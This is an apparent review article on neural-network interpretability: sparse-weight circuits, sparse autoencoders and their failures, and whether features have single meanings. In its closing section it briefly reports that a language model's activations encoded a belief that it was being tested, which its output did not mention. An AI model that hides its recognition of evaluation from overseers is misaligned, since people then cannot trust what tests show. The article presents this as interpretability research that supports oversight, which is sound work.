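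Drori also compared nodes and attention heads before and after pruning. One head attended mainly to the name in the full model, but equally to all words in the pruned circuit. One node was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit. Another node classified sentences as questions only after pruning.

The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must usually have used the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that used only the second name.

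A comment on the post suggests how this can happen. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 3. Switching off both changes nothing, so the search can discard them, even though switching off only one would change the answer. When the search can switch off thousands of nodes, many such combinations are possible. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off, to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit whose loss stayed low under this test would not depend on such cancellations.

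Another commenter, apparently from the original team, called the evidence about changed nodes and attention patterns "very crisp". That team had generally found that averages give smaller circuits than zeros. Drori agrees that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but that this is little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from other, randomly chosen inputs. The criticism mainly weakens the 16-fold comparison, because nobody knows whether the gap would be as large with a more faithful method. It is less of a problem for the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes by the full model.

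### Single meanings beyond the task

A neuron that does one thing in a string-closing task may do something else in other code. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of the string-closing circuit on all kinds of training data and found that "some but not all" had exactly one meaning. For example, channel 83, as written by the attention head, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it is so clear, but they describe randomly chosen nodes as only "somewhat interpretable".

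They also say that in harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful in any network, or that the models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while sparse autoencoders often have millions of latents. The first explanation would mean that removing all the sharing is never worthwhile, and the second that a larger model could remove it.

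In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked beyond single tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large sample of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

Each function predicted where a weight mattered. To score it, the researchers kept the weight only in those places and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the weight entirely was recovered. They also ran the test with the weight kept only where the function predicted it did not matter. A function passed if the first test recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and the second no more than 25%. It also had to select at most half of the text, because a function that selected all of it would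 otherwise always pass.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose description passed on new text. The last column is stricter because it requires a reliably high average over ten separate samples.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
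| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, another version of the study, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones in its abstract, which matches the easier test. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they have the same architecture. Under the stricter test, the sparse one had about six times the dense one's share of explained weights. Part of this gap may arise because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, so there is less for a description to explain.

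In both sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Some of these probably have a clear role that the functions couldn't express, because the functions use only nearby words. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier tokens. A weight that depends on a broader feature, such as "this passage is about a person", would also fail. The share of weights that passed is therefore a lower bound on the share with a clear role, and it depends on the concepts available for describing a weight, as the ontology view would predict.

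A neuron can have several meanings even if each of its weights can be explained. For example, a neuron that responded to both cats and cars could have one clear weight for each. To find out whether a neuron has a single meaning, one has to compare all its weights.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this for a few neurons, including the two in the string-closing circuit. The descriptions of the inputs to neuron 863 that the circuit doesn't use also concern double quotes, for example in dictionaries or in strings at the start of a function. Not all of these descriptions are reliable, and one scored zero. The other inputs of neuron 2790 likewise concern single quotes. This is good evidence that at least some of the unused edges serve the same meaning in other situations.

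A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and only the strongest 20 had effects large enough to study. Six of these raise its activation on verbs of speech, and three lower it on related verbs such as "thought" and "believed". Others respond to punctuation or particular words. The neuron seems to have one meaning, but picking out that meaning precisely takes many connections.

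These examples suggest that some neurons in sparse models have one meaning across ordinary text. We can't tell from them how common such neurons are, because the researchers did not choose them at random. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested 100 random neurons, but in a model that limits active neurons instead of weights. The neurons averaged 0.87 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss and an eighth as many neurons.

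### Cheaper routes and bridges to dense models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes avoiding the drawbacks of sparse training by either developing more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Most follow-up work has tried the second approach.

The simplest approach is to remove weights from a trained model, as *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) did with an image classifier. Removing 90% of the weights left the circuits for individual classes with about a ninth as many weights as before. The whole network had a tenth as many, so the circuits did not take up a smaller share of it. Their share was slightly larger when circuits were compared at equal accuracy in reproducing the model's behaviour. Removing weights after training apparently does not reorganise the computation in the way that training with sparse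 weights may.

Training a dense model further to make it sparse can reorganise it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention patterns of existing models sparse. In GPT-2, the new circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40–50%. The researchers regard this as a success because they wanted a simpler model, not a description of the old one, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to understand the original. The method also leaves the problem of mixed neurons mostly untouched, since it changes attention. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead looks for a sparse description of a dense model's existing weights, so it doesn't require sparse training.

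Gao and colleagues tried to link sparse and dense models with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a pair of maps at each layer that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

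If the translation works, changing one readable channel in the sparse model should have a predictable effect on the dense model. In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that began with a double quote, then set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote and translated that change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

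These were small, four-layer models, and the researchers picked both channels by hand. The results suggest that some of the sparse model's concepts have counterparts in the dense model, at least as directions, though the dense model's neurons can remain just as polysemantic.

With a bridge, people would still use the dense model for everyday work, and would use the sparse one only to explain it. That avoids the compute needed to run a sparse model for every user, but someone still has to train a sparse model as capable as the dense one. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the compute for training by using only text that involves a particular behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request.

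## Whether features extracted from trained networks have single meanings

Polysemantic neurons would do little harm if each feature had its own direction and researchers could find those directions after training. The network could keep its shared neurons and low running costs. Researchers could interpret the directions instead of the neurons, without having to train a second, sparser model to explain the network.

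Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic turned to this approach in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) after failing to prevent polysemanticity by changing the architecture. They had trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. To see why, suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and its text has four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not make a language model fully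 monosemantic. Weight-sparse models have since come closer, though many of their neurons still have several meanings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes a layer's activations $x$ and computes a strength $z_i$ for each latent. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions $d_i$ in those strengths to get an approximation $\hat x$:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\, d_i$$

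Here $e_i$ is the direction the encoder uses to detect latent $i$, and $b_i$ and $c$ are biases. The number of latents, $F$, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

in the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The first term rewards accuracy. The second is a penalty on active latents, so that only a few fire on each input. It includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

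This objective does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate description of the activations uses the network's own features. The objective also does not depend on what later layers do with the activations, so researchers can use a latent's effect on the network's output as an independent check.

Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful methods for finding sparse descriptions, partly because those methods might find features that the network itself can't extract. An encoder is similar to one of the network's own layers, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the network is.

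### The founding results

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. In a second model, trained from a different random seed, an autoencoder found a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first latent.

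Bricken and colleagues had picked this latent because it was easy to check. For a broader comparison, one of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples of both weak and strong activation. The median score for latents was 12, and scores above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, so the rater could not guess what the typical neuron represented. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss.

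Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million latents. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although they trained the autoencoder only on text. Others respond to sarcasm or errors in code. Changing such latents changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. But the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest one, 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues admitted that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the latents matched what the model computes.

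These latents describe the residual stream, whose axes have no special meaning. The results are therefore evidence about whether directions have single meanings, but provide little evidence about whether neurons do.

Chris Olah, who worked on both studies, was very optimistic. AISafety.info quotes him as calling superposition "primarily an engineering problem — hard, but less fundamental risk", but says others, such as Ryan Greenblatt, were more sceptical. Olah's view makes sense if larger and better autoencoders keep finding more of a network's features, but later work has found several ways they can go wrong.

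### Why a latent can miss its own concept

In a sample of text, the Arabic latent failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", and each time another Arabic latent fired instead. Chanin and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, showed that the training objective can cause such failures, an effect they call absorption.

Suppose a network has a direction $w_1$ for "begins with S" and a direction $w_2$, at right angles to it, for the word "short". Both have length 1. Every input with the feature for "short" also has the feature for S, so the activations are $w_1$ for other words with S, $w_1 + w_2$ for "short", and zero for everything else. The obvious autoencoder has one latent for each feature. But consider a whole family of autoencoders without biases, in which $\delta$ can be anything from 0 to 1:

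$$e_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2,\quad d_1 = w_1,\qquad e_2 = w_2,\quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

| Input | S latent | "Short" latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with S | $1$ | $0$ | $w_1$ |
| "Short" | $1-\delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)w_1 + w_2 + \delta w_1 = w_1 + w_2$ |

The reconstruction is exact for every value of $\delta$, but the strengths on "short" add up to $2-\delta$. A penalty on their sum is therefore lowest at $\delta = 1, where the S latent does not fire on "short". Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction, as Templeton and colleagues do, weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because the penalty on "short" still falls from 2 to $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41, as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1.

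Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent detects words that begin with S fairly well but does not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. To test whether the "short" latent also carries information about the first letter, they switched it off. The score of the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the "begins with S" direction from the "short" latent, the effect disappeared.

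In a wider test, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with the number of latents. These rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

Absorption is a fault of the autoencoder. In the example, the network has two separate features, each with a single meaning, and they aren't even in superposition. But the autoencoder produces an S latent with unexplained exceptions and a "short" latent that stands for two things. Someone who looks only at the inputs that activate the S latent most strongly won't notice anything wrong, because those inputs all begin with S.

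The example also violates the main condition in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, that the data contain every combination of features, because "short" never occurs without its S. Real text contains many such hierarchies (every poodle is a dog), so absorption is unlikely to be limited to spelling.

### More latents than features

A larger autoencoder often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their autoencoder with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while the one with 4,096 had three and the one with 16,384 had many more.

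They suggested that the network has a fixed set of true features, many of them in clusters with similar directions, and that a small autoencoder summarises each cluster. Some of their evidence fits this well. In one example, the split follows a difference in what the model predicts. A latent for "the" in mathematical text makes words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely, and in a larger autoencoder, a narrower latent for "the" in writing about machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

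However, splitting can also happen when the data contain no finer features to find. Makelov and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, considered data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the correct list has two entries. For every penalty weight up to about 7, a randomly constructed list of 1,000 latents did better on the training objective than the best possible list of two. The extra latents presumably help by describing where in its cloud each point lies.

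Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small. In sentences with two names, the autoencoder spread a binary property, whether a name comes first or second, over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with no apparent theme.

Using fewer latents isn't a safe solution either. An autoencoder with too few latents can lower its error by merging features that tend to occur together, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. Allowing too few latents to be active at once has a similar effect.

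Splitting and hedging are also faults of the tool. The example with two clouds shows how far the number of latents can exceed the number of features.

### Do different autoencoders find the same latents?

If latents are the network's own units, retraining the autoencoder should produce the same ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 3,072 latents, from different random seeds. For 94% of the latents in one, the other had a latent whose direction was within about 45 degrees. Random directions in a space with many dimensions almost never come that close, so chance doesn't explain the agreement, but latents 45 degrees apart could still differ in meaning.

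Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. As a group, though, they lay in much the same low-dimensional subspaces from run to run. The autoencoders had apparently captured the same information but divided it among their latents differently.

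This is a more serious problem than absorption for anyone who hopes to list a network's features. They can still hope to list the features captured by the stable latents, but for the rest, there may be no fact about which directions within the subspace are the features, or there may be one that can't be found with this objective.

Autoencoders of different sizes also learn different latents. Leask and colleagues found latents in a large autoencoder that had no close match in a small one. Adding these latents to the small autoencoder reduced its squared error by about 10%, so they carried information it had lacked.

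They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a large autoencoder's latents to test whether those latents are basic units. With 2,304 dictionary entries, the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variance among the 49,152 directions, using about four entries per direction. A latent that seems to have one specific meaning may therefore combine several more general meanings.

The penalty is a reason to expect such combinations. Suppose "French" and "legal text" have directions of length 1 at right angles. On a French contract, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2, while one latent for "French legal text" incurs 1.41, as in the absorption example. If French contracts are common enough, a latent for the combination is worthwhile even if the network never treats the combination as a unit.

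But the second autoencoder left 45% of the variance unexplained, and Leask and colleagues looked only at directions. They did not test whether the parts fire or affect the output as their proposed meanings imply. The result is evidence against treating latents as basic units, but it does not show whether the network has basic units.

### How well random directions score

Researchers could correct for all these problems if they had a good test of whether latents match features, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual tests are poor.

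They started with synthetic data so that they would know the true features. The data had 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and each input contained an average of 20. When all features were equally common, a design called TopK, which allows exactly 20 latents to fire on each input, found 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, with one finding only three.

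In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. Each design explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features.

This was a demanding test, because the compressed-sensing formula $k\ln(d/k)$ gives about 100 for these numbers, the same as the number of dimensions, so recovery may only just have been possible. TopK's success in the simpler version shows that the activations there did contain enough information.

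Korznikov and colleagues then studied Gemma-2-2B, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three kinds of control. The first kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, the second let them move only within about 37 degrees of those values, and the third kept the encoder's directions fixed. All other parameters were trained.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Controls |
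|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when a latent fires from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The controls are less random than they may seem, because their unfrozen parts can learn a lot. Even a direction allowed to move only 37 degrees can reach an inner product of 0.6 with the direction it moves towards, which is far more than chance would produce in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream. The controls may therefore have found some real features. But if a score barely changes when the directions can hardly learn, it is weak evidence that the learned directions are right. Coherent top examples are weak evidence about neurons for a similar reason, since random directions have them too.

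Other tests do distinguish trained latents from controls. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones when Makelov and colleagues tried to control how GPT-2 Small handles names by editing a few latents. In a study of a model trained on chess, the latents of the best autoencoders could be used to reconstruct 85% of the board, compared with only 1% when the model itself had random weights. But simple probes reached 98%, so the latents still missed some of the information in the model.

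Marks and colleagues (2025) provide probably the best evidence that people can rely on the meanings of latents. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from descriptions of people, using data in which gender always predicted profession. In the small model Pythia-70M, they identified 67 latents that influenced the classifier. A person examined these latents and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 latents at random made no difference. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose only from 18% to 50%. This was a single task, and the person knew which cue to look for. But the improvement would be hard to explain if the interpretations were mostly wrong.

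The random controls therefore mainly cast doubt on the standard tests, which makes much of the evidence for single-meaning latents weaker than it looked. They provide little evidence that such features don't exist.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations exactly, and researchers call the remainder its dark matter. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the unexplained share of the variance was roughly

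$$0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317}$$

for an autoencoder with $F$ latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. If the formula holds for larger autoencoders, which nobody has shown, no number of latents would bring the share below about 19%.

Engels and colleagues could predict the size of the remainder quite accurately from the activations with a simple linear formula, so it is far from random noise. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on many of the same passages as smaller ones, so adding latents doesn't simply remove the errors one by one.

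The share of variance an autoencoder misses doesn't show how much the missing part matters to the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a concept's direction into two parts. The smaller part, a combination of a few directions chosen for their influence on which words the model is likely to produce, accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped this part for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the larger part. These results are for concept directions, not an autoencoder's errors, but they show that a component with little of the variance can have most of the effect. Marks and colleagues tested the errors directly and found that removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted their model.

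Some of the remainder comes from the autoencoder itself. The penalty makes it underestimate features even if it has found the right directions. For a single feature of strength $a$ and a direction of length 1, training minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ over the estimate $z$, which gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. Rare features that the autoencoder has not learned also end up in the remainder.

Engels and colleagues suggest that another part is dense, meaning it is active on most inputs and not confined to a small set of directions. Some of what the network represents would then not be sparse, which would count against the view that activations are sums of a few features. But their method of separating the dense part relies on an assumption about the autoencoder's errors, and if that assumption is wrong, the dense part is smaller than it appears.

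### Circles and curves

The failures described so far involve features that could each be represented by one direction, but in a separate paper, Engels and colleagues found some features that may need two. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a plane, and they represent the months the same way. A circle is useful for calendar arithmetic because moving forward three days is the same rotation from any starting day.

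An autoencoder can hide this structure. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The projection onto Wednesday's direction is 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other days. With a threshold above 0.62, the latent fires only for Wednesday. Seven such latents describe the circle accurately, and each seems to have a single meaning, but the order of the days is represented in the arrangement of the latents' directions, not in any one latent.

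To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues replaced only the part of the activations that lies in its plane. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. They conclude that the plane contains enough information to give the answer, but not that the model computes by rotating around the circle. GPT-2 Small also has clear circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clear circle doesn't imply that a model can use it.

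Prieto and colleagues (2026) offer a different account, in which the circle consists of ordinary one-dimensional features. They compressed twelve correlated features, one for each month, and got a similar circle. We would expect this mathematically if the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year and falls with distance. In that case, the two patterns that explain the most variance among the months (apart from their average) are a sine wave and a cosine wave with a period of one year. Plotting the months against these waves gives a circle.

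On this account, each feature still has one direction, and the circle is a form of superposition that places related features next to each other. If Engels and colleagues are right that the whole circle is one feature, then the features for days and months each need more than one direction. Each would still have a single meaning, since "day of the week" is one property with seven values.

A second paper by Gurnee and colleagues, from 2026, is harder to dismiss because it shows a model using a curved representation. In a task that involves counting characters, the model represents the count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions and manipulates that curve to carry out the task. The autoencoder breaks the curve into pieces, with different latents for different ranges of the count.

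Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of fragmentation in Llama-3.1-8B using five autoencoder designs. Reconstructing a curve accurately took far more latents than the curve has dimensions. Among the latents that represented years, some responded to a decade and others to the last digit. Checking which latents fired together was often more useful for finding which belonged together than comparing their directions.

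A latent for "the 1990s" describes part of a larger feature, and someone who reads latents one at a time will not see the whole. These results count against the view that each feature is a single direction, and against reading latents in isolation. They count against single-meaning features only if a feature must be a direction.

### Where the matter stood in late 2026

As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed absorption, splitting and instability among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. In a July 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Klindt and colleagues examined when extraction should work. According to Shi and colleagues, Klindt's framework combines identifiability theory, which concerns whether the data determine the features at all, compressed sensing, which concerns whether a method can recover them, and numerical measures of interpretability, which evaluate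 the result. The results above suggest why all three are needed. Autoencoders have scored well on such measures without recovering the features, and absorption occurs in data where the objective doesn't favour the correct list of features.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that extraction may be largely unnecessary because neurons are already readable. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, reports the essay's main estimate, which comes from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit separately counted each neuron's positive and negative sides, which Cammarata calls poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

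Cammarata has also changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron. He now thinks it detects a pointed V shape, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. It also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its output in the opposite direction. If these results hold up, they are good evidence for his view, because flames are a new trigger that it predicts. The best-known polysemantic neuron would then be one of those that only look mixed to people with the wrong concept in mind. This wouldn't explain why the same network spreads its car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

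The 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata allows a neuron to have offshoots of its main meaning, such as a neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that this definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also warned against comparing the 90% with the figure of about 2% from Cammarata's earlier work at OpenAI, because the two measured different things. The estimate suggests that many neurons in large language models are easier to understand than researchers had assumed, but they may not be strictly monosemantic, since a neuron with a main job and a few offshoots may still respond to several distinct concepts.

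Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped trying to break networks down completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025, that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems with measurable practical results. Anthropic's team, which had produced both of the founding results, followed a year later. It used to aim at a full understanding of networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts, and now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team changed course partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to get, but most of its reasons are practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and the team needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already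 happened. A change of priorities for such reasons is weak evidence about whether single-meaning features exist.

Some newer methods don't need a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and another reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The researchers trained the two copies together to make the reconstruction accurate. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

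A sentence can mention several features, a position on a curve or a vague mixture, so this method can describe activations that don't divide neatly into single-meaning directions. But training rewards only the reconstruction and doesn't explicitly require the descriptions to be faithful to what the model is doing, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check their findings with other methods.
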